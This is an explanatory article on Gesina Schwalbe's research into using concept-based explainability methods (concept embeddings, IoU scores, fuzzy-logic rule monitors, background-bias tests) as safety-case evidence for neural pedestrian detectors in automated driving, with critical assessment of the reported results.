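# Gesina Schwalbe on explainability as evidence for the safety of machine learning

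## What role does Schwalbe give explanations in a safety case?

Gesina Schwalbe is a German computer scientist who works on explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), which develops methods for presenting what a trained model has learned or done in a form people can understand. She also works on the safety of the neural networks that find pedestrians and other road users in the camera images of automated cars. She wrote her doctoral thesis at the car supplier Continental and has been a junior professor at Ulm University since April 2026, according to her *About* page. The thesis argues that explanation methods should supply part of the evidence a manufacturer needs before it can call a network-based driving function safe.

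Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks*, claims that "opening the black-box" is "inevitable for sufficient confidence in safety". Her working hypothesis is a weaker claim, that concept analysis, a branch of explainable AI, "can substantially contribute" to the safety argument for a perception network. A concept is a scene, object, object part (such as an arm) or attribute (such as a colour or texture) that a person can find in an image and name in ordinary language. Concept analysis links these concepts to a network's intermediate outputs, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

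Both claims start from what engineers already know. Nobody can fully specify how a pedestrian looks, but people can put much of what they know about pedestrians into words. Heads usually belong to a person, arms and legs are both limbs, a street light is no sign of a pedestrian, and people tend not to fly. A requirement stated in terms of such concepts and relations is a symbolic requirement. It is hard to check on a network, because the network takes in pixels and puts out a handful of object classes, and nothing in between carries a label such as "head". To check whether the network satisfies the rule about heads, an assessor must first find out whether and where it encodes heads, and Schwalbe uses explanations for this. This approach assumes that a safe network has to satisfy such rules internally, which needs defending because one could instead simply test whether the network finds pedestrians.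 Schwalbe's defence depends on how safety cases work.

### The safety case and the pedestrian detector

Before a car manufacturer puts a system on the road that could injure people, it has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, usually through a safety case. Schwalbe adopts the safety researchers Bishop and Bloomfield's definition of a safety case as a convincing and valid argument, backed by a documented body of evidence, that a system is adequately safe for a given application in a given environment. Evidence is any documented result that supports a claim in the argument, such as a test report, inspection findings, a mathematical proof, or a record that a team followed a good development process. Parts of the reasoning may be strictly deductive, probabilistic or only qualitative.

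Engineers build the safety case from both ends. From the top, they list the hazards, turn them into safety goals, and break the goals down into requirements for each part of the system. From the bottom, they collect evidence for those requirements. Many draw the result as a tree in goal structuring notation, with claims at the branching points and evidence at the leaves. They also need to justify the links in the tree, since a test report is worth little if it doesn't bear on the claim above it. Likewise, an explanation, such as a picture of what a network has learned, becomes evidence only when someone states which claim it supports and why.

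Schwalbe's running example is a pedestrian detector that can brake a car automatically. A camera delivers single high-resolution images of city traffic, and a convolutional network, a common type for image tasks, draws boxes around the pedestrians and cyclists in them. Other software estimates distances and tracks the people from image to image. A separate monitor checks the detector during the drive, and a voting component makes the final decision about braking. If the detector misses a person, the car may hit them. It can also report a person who is not there, in which case the car brakes for nothing and the vehicle behind may run into it. A manufacturer therefore cannot make the car safe by having the detector report a pedestrian at the slightest suspicion.

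The relevant standard is ISO 26262, which covers the functional safety of road vehicles. Engineers using it rank a hazard by how probable and how severe the harm could be, and by how well the people involved could still avert it, for example by braking in time. The rank determines how much assurance work the hazard requires.

### Why the usual evidence weakens

A conventional component can be supported by field data showing that it has worked safely for years. In 2022 Schwalbe could not point to such data for perception networks in automated driving, or to a reference system on the market, and she found little agreed best practice to follow instead. The safety case therefore relies more on verification, for which ISO 26262 suggests testing, manual inspection, and formal or semi-formal proof.

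Testing relies on assumptions that engineers seldom have to state. A test shows how software behaves on one input. To generalize to nearby inputs, the tester must assume that the output does not change unpredictably. To generalize to the inputs between two tests, the tester must also know every factor that could change the output along the way. Neural networks can violate both assumptions. A change to an image that a person would not notice can change the output, so each test covers a much smaller range of nearby inputs than the tester supposes. Because a network learns from correlations in its training data, its output may also depend on factors that a person would not think to vary. In an open world, engineers cannot list every scene a car may meet, nor can they formally describe which arrays of pixels are realistic images, so they have no sound way to measure how much of the input space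 their tests have covered.

Inspection is difficult for a different reason. A reviewer can follow the logic of ordinary code but learns almost nothing from reading a network's weights, because a network usually spreads a piece of information over many units, and each unit helps encode several pieces. Formal verification needs the requirement in mathematical form, and current provers mostly handle only requirements stated as a range for the values of particular neurons. Nobody can state the rule about heads and persons that way without knowing which values represent a head. The provers also work poorly on networks of realistic size. Repair is harder than in ordinary software too. A programmer can add a routine for one special case and leave the rest alone, whereas retraining can change a network's behaviour on images unrelated to the fault, so every retraining requires another full verification.

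Schwalbe thinks many of ISO 26262's methods still apply to networks but become less effective for judging whether the trained model itself is safe. IEC 61508, the more general standard from which ISO 26262 derives, explicitly recommends against AI-based functions in safety-critical applications. Anyone building a safety case around a network therefore has to go beyond both standards. Of the obstacles above, explanation methods most directly address opacity and the gap between pixels and words, and help much less with the open world and brittleness.

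### The three branches of the argument

Schwalbe, Knie, Sämann and colleagues (2020) set out this division of labour most clearly in *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception in Automotive Applications*, written for a workshop at SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety. The paper gives a template for the part of a safety case that is specific to neural networks. Its seven authors came mostly from car makers and suppliers, including Volkswagen, Bosch and Valeo. Schwalbe says she contributed more than half of the content, focusing on the weaknesses of networks and the argument structure that follows from them, so the template's logic is largely hers.

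Schwalbe and her co-authors start from the known ways in which networks fail to generalise and demand evidence that each is under control, which leads to three requirements.

One is adequate performance on a model of the target domain. Engineers cannot test a network on the whole world, so they describe it by the attributes that matter, such as a pedestrian's age, how much of the body is hidden, and the weather, and test the network on these attributes and their combinations. If only a few training images show rain, the detector may do very badly in rain while its overall score stays high, so the argument has to cover every safety-critical subset separately.

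Another requirement is the correct use of concepts and logic. A biased training set could lead a network to report pedestrians below every traffic light, whatever their bodies look like. In the thesis, Schwalbe gives the opposite case of a network that does not associate heads with persons, and so would miss anyone whose body is hidden, even if the head is in plain view. The network's internal representation must contain the relevant concepts, and the network must reason correctly with them.

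The remaining requirement is stability under perturbation. The output should not change because of a deliberate attack on the image, a shift in the camera's position, or ordinary noise such as fog, dust on the lens or a faulty pixel.

The thesis also distinguishes these failures by the test images that would reveal them. The criterion is how images would have to differ from those on which the network should perform well, by default its training images, for it to fail unusually often. If changing one or two nameable attributes is enough, such as day to night, the fault is a simple lack of generalisation. If the failures follow a more complex rule that a person can still state in words, such as failing on people of whom only the head is visible, the fault lies in the network's logic. If the images differ only in something that has no name, such as a faint noise pattern, the network is unstable.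 Schwalbe concedes that simple faults and faults of logic can be similar.

Explanations serve mainly the branch on concepts and logic, which she names as the main focus of the methods in her thesis. Showing adequate performance requires large, well-chosen test sets, and showing stability requires perturbation tests and proofs. But the branches are connected, and the workshop paper explains why good test results do not suffice. Testers interpolate, so when the detector finds a pedestrian in one image, they assume it would still do so if a distant traffic light changed. Whether that assumption is justified depends on whether the traffic light plays any part in the detection, which is a fact about the network's internal logic. Evidence about concepts therefore also supports the inference from test results to behavior on the road.

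This is a good reason to want evidence about a network's inner workings, though it does not quite show that such evidence is necessary. A test set with enough images of people whose heads alone are visible would also reveal the fault with the heads, if somebody had thought to collect one. But nobody can anticipate every case in an open world, and a check on the rule itself may expose a fault that no collected image would have. The workshop paper leaves to future work how much risk such a check removes. Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues also hold that verification and validation alone cannot give enough confidence. They want evidence from how the network was designed and trained, and from safeguards elsewhere in the system, such as a monitor that discards doubtful outputs.

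### Explanations to look at and explanations to check

Suppose the detector has braked the car, and a heatmap shows which pixels most influenced its output. A passenger or an engineer may be satisfied to see that the bright area lies on a pedestrian's legs, but the heatmap explains only this one image. An assessor judging a safety case needs a claim about the network in general, for example that it encodes legs to a stated degree of accuracy, and a measurement that someone else could repeat and that could have contradicted the claim.

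Schwalbe draws this contrast only in part. Where she discusses safety evidence, the people who use explanations are developers and auditors, and she does not explicitly contrast the ordinary user with the assessor. She distinguishes instead between qualitative methods, whose results a person inspects, and quantitative methods, whose results can be checked against a requirement. This distinction comes from a review she wrote with Martin Schels, a colleague at Continental. In *A Survey on Methods for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Based Systems* (2020), Schwalbe and Schels found the methods of ISO 26262 insufficient for machine learning and sorted the newer ones by the development phase in which they help. In the full text, reprinted in Schwalbe's thesis, they classed heatmaps, textual explanations and pictures of what single units respond to as qualitative analysis, which "may give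 experts valuable indications about misbehavior". They classed rule extraction and concept analysis as quantitative, and found few methods of that kind.

By 2022 she had become stricter about qualitative uses of explanations. Looking at explanations can help to find cases in which a network goes wrong, she writes, but in practice this is useful only if it leads to something further, such as a rule for constructing new test cases or a monitor that catches the same error on the road. Safety assessment may also require strong evidence about complex properties, and she sees two common approaches as inadequate for this. A simplified model that imitates the network may not be faithful enough to it, and the inputs and outputs alone may contain too few concepts. Assessors may then have to locate the concepts inside the network itself. Her argument suggests a distinction between explanations that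 satisfy a user and explanations that support a checkable claim, though her wording does not go quite that far.

Manual inspection still has a place in the scheme. Both parts of the branch on concepts and logic can draw on two sources of evidence. Experts can specify concepts and rules in advance and verify that the network complies with them, or they can extract what the network has learned and have a person judge whether it makes sense. Extraction can reveal things that nobody thought to specify, like the reliance on traffic lights, but its weak point is the person judging. Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues warn that an assessor will expect a network to react alike to whatever looks alike to a human, which it need not do. The assessment method can also mislead, so Schwalbe insists that it should add little complexity of its own. The small linear concept models on which she builds her tests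 meet that condition better than most.

### The years at Continental, 2019 to 2022

Schwalbe came to explanation through work on safety. Continental employed her during her doctorate, which Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg supervised. The earliest machine-learning talk in her list *Publications*, which she gave with Jing Xiao at an industry conference in Potsdam in June 2019, was about the safety argument for highly automated driving, and its title does not mention explanation. Later that year, Schwalbe and Schmid (2019), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization for the ISO 26262 Safety Case of Neural Networks*, summarized the problem of her thesis. Car makers need requirements that they can verify formally, but the opacity of perception networks makes such requirements hard to formulate. Schwalbe and Schels (2019), in *Strategies for Safety Goal Decomposition for Neural Networks*,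 listed four new concerns that networks bring into a safety argument, namely representative test cases, robustness, inner representation and logic, and failure detection. The first three correspond closely to the branches of the 2020 template, and failure detection reappears there among the system-level safeguards.

The survey with Schels appeared in 2020 at ERTS, a congress on embedded systems in Toulouse. Schwalbe states that its content was entirely hers and that Schels helped with style and focus. The survey ends by listing what was still missing, which included powerful solvers, ways to include expert knowledge, ways to validate that data are representative and models diverse, and "model introspection with provable guarantees". The thesis takes up the last of these, although it delivers quantitative measurements, which are weaker than guarantees. *Concept Enforcement and Modularization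 as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020), a companion paper at the same congress, set out a programme for addressing this gap. It placed concept analysis in a first version of the argument tree and tested it on a small classifier of traffic signs, with the digits on speed-limit signs as the concepts.

The pedestrian detector came from KI Absicherung ("AI assurance"), a project that also paid for part of her work. Fraunhofer IKS, in *AI assurance*, lists 28 partners and names the German car industry's association, the VDA, as the initiator. According to Fraunhofer IAIS in *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, manufacturers, suppliers and research institutes had worked on the project since the summer of 2019 with money from the federal economics ministry, and were due to present their results in Berlin in June 2022. Blank (2022), in *Assurance Methodology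 for In-vehicle AI*, describes the goal as a safety argument that systematically identifies the insufficiencies of AI functions, makes them measurable and mitigates them. Blank adds that the project used pedestrian detection as its demonstration and was meant to lead to a consensus across the industry. Schwalbe's 2020 template, which acknowledges the project's funding, also moves from weakness to requirement to evidence.

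In the talk *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, Schwalbe (2023) gave the project's vision as making the safety of such functions "provable". She claims less in her thesis, which she defended on 24 October 2022. There she credits her methods with relieving "some of the pain points", namely compliance with symbolic knowledge and the structure of the argument. She leaves other problems open, including robustness, the coverage of test data, the shift between the training images and the road, and confidence in the machine-learning software itself.

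## How does concept analysis produce evidence that can be checked?

Schwalbe's tests all start from a concept model, a small classifier that uses the output of one layer of a trained network to predict where in the image a concept such as "eye" appears. She adapted the procedure from Net2Vec, a 2018 method by the computer vision researchers Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi. The procedure does not alter the network, so an assessor can apply it to a detector someone else trained.

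### Training and scoring a concept model

The assessor first chooses a concept and marks where it appears in a set of images. Schwalbe automated most of this work. MS COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, already records the positions of many people's joints and eyes, so her program could draw a disc over each eye, wrist or ankle and thick lines along the arms and legs. The resulting masks are rough, but they take almost no effort to make.

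The assessor then picks a layer. The output of a convolutional layer is a coarse grid laid over the image, with a list of numbers at each grid position. The concept model multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score(p) = σ(w · a(p) + b)

Here a(p) is the list of numbers at position p, w is the list of weights, b is the constant and σ is the squeezing function. The same weights apply at every position. Training adjusts them until the scores are high over eyes and low elsewhere. The trained list w is the concept embedding, which gives the direction that represents "eye" in the layer's latent space (the space of its possible outputs).

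To test the concept model on images it has not seen, the assessor enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the image and counts every pixel above a cut-off, usually 0.5, as part of an eye. Intersection over union (IoU) then measures how well the predicted regions fit the true ones, by dividing their total overlap across all test images by their total combined area. Two regions of equal size that share half their area have an IoU of one third. The assessor repeats this for other layers and takes the highest score as the network's score for the concept.

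The concept model must be simple for its score to count as evidence about the network. A large classifier could learn to find eyes even from raw pixels, so a good score would partly reflect what the classifier itself had learned. A weighted sum can do little more than detect a distinction that the layer already makes. Its weights also form a single vector that an assessor can compare with the vector of another concept. However, such a simple model may miss a concept that the network encodes in a more complicated way.

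In her thesis, Schwalbe uses concept models to test five requirements, which spell out the branch of the safety argument on concepts and logic:

1. The network encodes the concepts that matter for its task. A pedestrian behind a parked car may show only a face, so a detector should encode eyes.
2. Concepts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. "Arm" should be closer to "leg" than to "eye".
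3. Features that are irrelevant to the task make no difference. The network should encode a leg in the same way whether the person is near or far.
4. The rules that the network has learned look right to a person who inspects them.
5. The network obeys rules that experts have stated in advance, such as "eyes usually imply a person or an animal".

### Scores without a pass mark

For the first requirement, the test result is the IoU itself. Schwalbe compared two detectors of the same design (SSD), one trained on computer-rendered street scenes made for the KI Absicherung project and the other on A2D2, Audi's collection of real camera images. She also tested DeeplabV3, a network that assigns a class to every pixel. In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks* (2022), Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid scored two more detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1. All the concept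 models learned from MS COCO photographs.

| Network | IoU for eye | IoU for leg |
|---|---|---|
| SSD trained on rendered scenes | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| SSD trained on A2D2 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| DeeplabV3, late layer | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| DeeplabV3, early layer | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| EfficientDet D1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Neither the thesis nor the papers set a minimum score for a safety case, so it is unclear whether 0.25 is enough. In *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, Schwalbe (2021) calls most of her scores "convincing" but doesn't say what score would be too low.

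A fixed pass mark would be hard to justify, because the score depends on much besides the network. The ground-truth regions are only discs and lines, the grid is coarse, and the same small misplacement lowers IoU more for an eye than for a leg. The score also depends on the cut-off. For ankles in EfficientDet, Schwalbe and colleagues report an IoU of 0.059 at the usual cut-off of 0.5 and 0.142 at the best one, with the same network and concept model.

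A low score therefore does not prove that the concept is missing. The original version of Net2Vec, for example, scored below 0.05 on average for parts of objects, and Schwalbe points out that a model can achieve this by marking every pixel as positive. She changed how the concept models were trained, mainly the optimiser, learning rate, batch size and error measure, and the scores rose considerably on the same networks. She accepts in her thesis that a concept model may still fail because its training went badly. A low score is a reason to check the labels and the training first, and then the network.

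A high score shows that the layer contains information about eyes in an easily readable form, but it does not show whether the detector uses that information when it decides that a person is present. To set a pass mark for the score, somebody would have to show how it relates to the rate of a failure that matters on the road, such as missing people when only their faces are visible.

Schwalbe claims that concept scores are linked to performance in general, based on the comparison of the two SSD detectors. In the caption, she says the detector trained on A2D2 has about 1.5 times the mean average precision (a standard measure of detection quality) of the other. Yet her table gives the detector trained on rendered scenes higher concept scores for all six body parts, by factors of 1.23 to 1.72. If both the caption and the table are correct, the better detector has the worse concept scores, which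 counts against her claim. She probably swapped the names somewhere, since she treats the two ratios as agreeing in the main text, but even then the comparison covers only two networks.

The 2022 paper offers some independent support for a link between concept quality and performance. Mask R-CNN finds people better than EfficientDet, with an IoU of 0.81 against 0.68 for whole persons, and it has higher concept scores for all five body parts tested. But it is also about three times as large and has a different design, and either difference could explain both advantages. The link is plausible, but the evidence for it so far comes from two pairs of networks.

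### Comparing embeddings

The second and third requirements concern the directions of the embeddings. To compare two of them, Schwalbe uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the 2021 study, Schwalbe computed it between the vectors for leg, arm, foot, hand and eye in Mask R-CNN and the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG16. No pair had a negative similarity. Eyes differed most from the other parts, hands were close to arms, and feet were close to legs.

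A person would expect this, but some of it follows from the labels. Schwalbe marked a hand with a disc at the wrist, where her line for the arm also ends, and a foot with a disc at the ankle, where her line for the leg ends. Concept models trained on overlapping regions will tend to have similar weights whatever the network has learned. The distance between the eye and limb concepts is better evidence, because those regions rarely overlap.

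Most of the 2021 study deals with body size. A detector that encoded the legs of near and distant people differently might detect one group much better than the other. MS COCO does not record distances, so Schwalbe estimated each person's height in pixels from the lengths between joints, assuming standard body proportions, and sorted people into "far", "middle" and "close". For each body part, every group had more than 10,000 training examples and 300 test examples.

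She first trained concept models on limbs of all sizes and tested them on each size group separately. The scores differed no more than she expected, given that IoU penalizes small regions more harshly. For AlexNet and VGG16, she also trained concept models on one group at a time. These sometimes did worse on their own group than the models trained on all sizes, which suggests that the network encodes near and distant limbs at least partly in the same way. In the best layers, the embeddings from single groups had a cosine similarity of over 0.7 with those from all sizes, and the "far" group deviated most.

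Schwalbe concludes that the representations are "mostly" invariant to size. This is fair, since two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would have a similarity near 0. But a similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and again nobody has said what value would be too low. The study also left out very small people. Its "far" group begins at a fifth of the image height, and a pedestrian well down the road may be smaller than that. It would be useful for a braking system to detect these people early. The same kind of test can be used for other irrelevant features, such as the background, which Schwalbe studied later in Lübeck.

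### Rules for a person to inspect

An assessor can know what a network encodes without knowing how it reaches its outputs. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid, 2021) addresses the fourth requirement by building a proxy model, a set of readable rules that imitates the network.

Schwalbe and her colleagues made pictures of faces with the eyes, nose and mouth in their proper places or mixed up, and trained three networks to tell the two kinds apart. They then used concept models for eyes, nose and mouth, each based on 500 labelled pictures, to locate these features from the networks' intermediate outputs. The lowest IoU score, which measures how well the predicted and labelled regions overlap, was about 0.23. A program turned the locations into statements such as "this picture contains a nose" and "the nose is above the mouth".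 Finally, they used inductive logic programming to search for logical rules, built from these statements, that reproduced a network's answers on 100 pictures.

The rule for VGG16 was that a picture shows a proper face if it contains a nose above a mouth and another part above the nose. A reviewer can quickly judge whether this rule is sensible. It makes sense, although it does not require two eyes, and the part above the nose has to be an eye only because the pictures contain no other kinds of face part.

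Rabold and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of pictures on which the rules and the network give the same answer. Over 1,998 test pictures, it was 99.05% for AlexNet, 99.60% for VGG16 and 99.75% for ResNeXt-50. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the networks sorted more than 99% of the pictures correctly, and any rule that also sorts them correctly will agree with the networks almost every time, however it reaches its answers. The pictures that a network got wrong would be a better test, but there were fewer than 20 for each network, and the paper does not report separately how the rules did on them. The 100 pictures used to find the rules also came from the test set.

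The result shows that the features found inside the network are enough to reproduce its decisions, but not that the network decides by the rule the reviewer reads. Rabold and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether eyes, nose and mouth cover everything the networks rely on, and that their pictures are "rather constructed". In street scenes, the list of relevant concepts would be much longer, and nobody could be sure it was complete.

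### Rules for a program to check

The fifth requirement comes closest to an ordinary engineering test, because experts first write down a rule and a program then checks whether the network follows it. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid used the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. They took the body-part scores from their concept models and the "person" score from the detector's output.

Scores between 0 and 1 do not fit ordinary logic, in which a statement is either true or false. The authors therefore use fuzzy logic, which allows any truth value in between. In one version, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, the truth of "if A, then B" is

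min(1, 1 − a + b)

where a and b are the truth values of A and B. The rule is fully true as long as b is at least as high as a, and it loses truth by the amount by which a exceeds b.

In an invented example, the concept model gives a pixel a score of 0.8 for "eye", while the detector gives it only 0.3 for "person". The truth value of "eye implies person" is then min(1, 1 − 0.8 + 0.3) = 0.5. The monitor subtracts this value from 1 and raises an alarm if the result reaches a chosen threshold. Here the result is 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would trigger an alarm but 0.6 would not. Ordinary logic with a cut-off at 0.5 would treat this pixel the same as one with scores of 0.99 and 0.01, although the second conflict is much more serious.

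The monitor cannot catch a missed pedestrian if the network also fails to detect a body part. If a pedestrian stands in deep shadow and both scores are 0.1, the rule is fully true, so the monitor raises no alarm and the car may still hit the pedestrian. The monitor can also raise a false alarm. A dog's eye might score 0.8 for "eye" and 0.1 for "person", which breaks the rule even though the detector is right that no person is there.

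Schwalbe and colleagues tested the monitor on MS COCO photographs with Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet. They counted an image as faulty if it contained a 33-by-33-pixel window in which at least half the pixels belonged to people the detector had missed. For EfficientDet, the monitor caught at least 98% of the faulty images at one threshold, and at least 60% of its alarms were correct. At a stricter threshold, at least 95% of the alarms were correct, but the lower bound on the share of faulty images caught fell to about a tenth.

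The first of these results is probably of little use. A randomly chosen faulty image gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen sound one in about 70% of cases for EfficientDet and 63% for Mask R-CNN, compared with 50% for guessing. With such a weak ranking, a threshold that catches 98% of the faulty images probably flags most of the sound ones too. The strict setting is more useful because its alarms are nearly always right. A braking system could act on them, as long as the safety case does not assume that the monitor will catch most errors.

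A second rule, that a person should have a body part, was meant to catch false detections of people. These were rare (1.6% of Mask R-CNN's detections and 0.03% of EfficientDet's), and the monitor could not find most of them without many false alarms.

To compare the networks, the authors also averaged the truth of the first rule over whole images, which gave 0.992 for Mask R-CNN and 0.981 for EfficientDet. These values are high partly because most pixels show no body part, and a rule of the form "if A, then B" is true wherever A is false. The averages can help to rank two networks on the same images, but they don't measure the share of cases handled correctly.

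An alarm may also result from an error in the concept model, whose IoU in this study was at best 0.44 and below 0.2 for some body parts. Schwalbe and colleagues concede that a broken rule does not necessarily mean a detection error. They add that rules about typical anatomy can carry human bias into the safety guarantee, which would matter for pedestrians whose bodies do not fit the rules.

Looking through the images that violated the rule most did reveal specific faults. In these images, EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered, and Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small around people partly hidden by objects or by their own limbs. A developer can respond to either fault by adding training images of that kind. A later paper, *Attack logics, not outputs* (2025), sets out to falsify such concept-based properties.

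## How did the Lübeck research change the position?

Schwalbe joined the University of Lübeck as a postdoc in January 2024. That September, the German research ministry began funding her own research group there, called chAI, for "correctable hybrid artificial intelligence". Schwalbe describes its subject as "neuro-symbolic integration for self-verifying and correctable AI". The group combines neural networks with knowledge that people can write down, such as traffic rules, so that engineers can check a network against the rules and correct it. Schwalbe moved to Ulm in April 2026 and still leads the group.

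In the thesis, explanations mainly supplied evidence about an already trained network. The University of Lübeck's *Junior Research Group Correctable Hybrid Artificial Intelligence (chAI)* adds correction, stating that safe use of networks in fields such as autonomous driving requires a guarantee that people can both verify and correct them.

Two talks show how her emphasis shifted. In May 2023, while still at Continental, Schwalbe told a meeting on safe and secure AI that to yield valid evidence, a method must in theory measure what the claim requires, be known to work, and be applied correctly. In *Erklärbare KI* ("Explainable AI"), a talk at a state conference on AI in Kiel in September 2024, Schwalbe (2024) listed assessors as a separate audience from end users and developers. Users need explanations to trust a system appropriately or to contest its decisions, whereas assessors need them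 to judge safety, fairness and legal compliance. The thesis had only implied this distinction. Her advice on checking an explanation method was "Measure it!", and her open problems included "It's broken; what now?" and "Guarantees instead of vague understanding".

### Repeating the measurement

Schwalbe had begun to test explanations before she left Continental. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, examined whether retraining a concept model gives the same result. Training starts from random weights and often uses few examples, so two runs on the same network can yield different vectors. If an assessor compared the vectors for "hand" and "arm", the result would then depend partly on chance.

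The authors score the stability of a concept in a given layer as

stability = separability × consistency

Separability is the average F1 score of the concept models from several training runs at telling the concept from other concepts. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of actual cases detected, and runs from 0 to 1.) Consistency is the average cosine similarity between the vectors from different runs. If the models reach an F1 of 0.9 but their vectors have an average similarity of only 0.5, the stability is their product, 0.45. An assessor can see from these scores that the models detect the concept well but along a different direction each time.

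In experiments on six convolutional networks, aggregating a layer's output into fewer numbers could make the concept vectors more stable, probably because a model with fewer weights needs fewer examples. Mikriukov and colleagues also studied concept attribution, which estimates how strongly a network's output depends on a concept. The concept score does not measure this. The usual estimate multiplies the concept vector by the gradient, the direction in latent space in which the output rises fastest. A slight change to the image can alter that gradient greatly. The problem was worse in early layers, where Mikriukov and colleagues advise smoothing the gradient.

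The study implies that a concept representation must be stable before a safety case can rely on it. Mikriukov and colleagues write that unstable representations "must be identified and only very cautiously used". This condition is necessary but weak, since a concept model can make the same mistake in every run.

### Changing the background

If nearly every photograph of a fox shows it in a field, a concept model can score well by responding to grass as well as fur. It will do worse on a fox crossing a road, but nobody will notice if the test photographs show fields too. In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) investigated how often concept models rely on the background in this way.

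The researchers used over 50 concepts from two public datasets, with 20 object classes from Pascal VOC and 50 from ImageNetS50, some of which overlap. The seven networks were five image classifiers and two object detectors of varied design. Both datasets mark the outline of each object, so the researchers could cut the object out and place it on a new background. This was a photograph of a real scene, a patchwork of pieces from several scenes, or a scene from an image generator. To test particular surroundings, they sorted real scenes into ten groups, including fields, snow, machinery (engine rooms) and roads (crosswalks and highways).

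The authors also trained concept models both the usual way, with one model for all images of a concept, and with a separate model for each image. Each separate model only has to tell the object in its image from the surroundings, and its weights are a local concept embedding. This embedding is of little use on other images, but the average of a concept's local embeddings works on new ones. In late layers, these averages scored a little higher than the usual models, with a mean IoU of 0.48 against 0.45, and they reacted slightly more to the background.

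The table gives the percentage change in IoU on roads and fields compared with arbitrary backgrounds, averaged over the late layers of all seven networks. A change of −10% would lower an IoU of 0.45 to about 0.41.

| Concept | Road, usual model | Road, averaged local models | Field, usual model | Field, averaged local models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | −2.3 | +1.9 | +1.1 | +3.9 |
| Car | −6.8 | −2.5 | +10.9 | +12.8 |
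| Cow | +0.2 | +0.5 | +8.8 | +7.6 |
| Red fox | −0.9 | −2.4 | +3.5 | +4.8 |
| Wild boar | +0.7 | +0.1 | +6.1 | +4.6 |
| Street sign | −9.7 | −5.3 | +9.5 | +3.7 |
| Boathouse | −9.6 | −13.2 | +19.3 | +24.2 |
| Grand piano | −6.2 | −4.5 | +6.4 | +4.1 |

With the usual models, road scenes lowered the score for 15 of the 20 Pascal VOC concepts and 40 of the 50 from ImageNetS50. Most of these drops were a few percent, and the largest drop from road scenes with either kind of model was 13.2%, for boathouses. Engine rooms lowered scores much more, by up to 43% for boats, but they matter little for driving.

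Schwalbe and colleagues call the road results alarming and give wild animals on roads as their main example, but their figures support this only weakly. The fox loses at most 2.4%, the boar loses nothing, and the two kinds of concept model disagree on whether a road makes people harder or easier to find. Fields probably help because they are plain, just as engine rooms probably hurt because they are full of detail. Schwalbe and colleagues suspect that the fox's gain on fields comes from a learned association with vegetation, but a grand piano gains about as much, and pianos are rarely photographed in fields.

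Indoor scenes, where most concepts are harder to detect, provide better evidence of learned association. With the usual models, results there fall by 12.5% for horses and 19.1% for cows but rise by 8.4% for cats. Some other effects may come from faulty labels. For example, a pasted highway may contain a real street sign, and the test would then count a correct detection of it as an error. The researchers filtered out scenes that another network flagged as possibly containing the concept. They found the same trends without the filter, but they concede that it makes mistakes.

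### Whose bias is it?

A concept model for foxes may do worse on roads because it learned from the assessor's photographs to rely on grass. It may also do worse because the network's layer encodes a fox on a road less clearly than a fox in a field. Only in the second case is the result a finding about the network, which the safety case is meant to cover.

To test whether the bias came from the photographs or the networks, Schwalbe and colleagues kept the networks unchanged and trained new concept models on objects with random backgrounds. Grass then no longer helps predict whether a fox is present, so the new model gains nothing by relying on it. If the score on roads recovers, the bias came from the photographs, but if a deficit remains, it may come from the network itself.

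The new concept models did clearly better on images with random backgrounds and lost little or nothing on the original images. Cow, dog, dining table, motorbike and person were among the concepts that improved markedly, and the researchers infer that the training photographs for these concepts were probably biased. Of these concepts, "person" matters most for a pedestrian detector. The procedure also takes little computation, since one new background per image and one late layer were enough to give useful results.

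The study does not report how much of the drop on roads remained for each concept after retraining, so the share due to the networks is unknown. Even a remaining drop would not prove that a network had learned a bias, because a cluttered scene can make the task too hard for a simple linear model. Schwalbe and colleagues ask whether the biases they found could be used to construct a case in which the network fails. They measured weaker concept models but have not yet shown a detector missing an animal because of such a bias.

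For a safety case, the result mainly affects how to interpret a concept score. The scores in Schwalbe's earlier work came from everyday photographs with their usual backgrounds. An IoU of 0.25 for "eye" on such photographs must hold up with other backgrounds before it supports the claim that a network encodes eyes. The 2025 study extends her earlier test for body size to backgrounds and applies it to the concept model as well as the network.

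### Attacking a rule

The 2022 monitor flagged images that broke a rule as they came up. In October 2025, Raik Dankworth of the Lübeck institute and Schwalbe proposed searching for such images deliberately. Their position paper, *Attack logics, not outputs*, builds on adversarial attacks, in which a program looks for the smallest change to an image that makes a network get it wrong.

An ordinary attack on a picture of a stop sign succeeds once the network no longer detects a stop sign. Dankworth and Schwalbe instead attack a rule, such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". The network's output shows whether it detects a stop sign, and concept models attached to its inner layers detect "red" and "octagonal". An attack breaks the rule if it finds an image in which both concepts are still detected but the stop sign is not. If the change only makes the sign look grey to the network, the rule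 still holds, because it applies only to signs detected as both red and octagonal.

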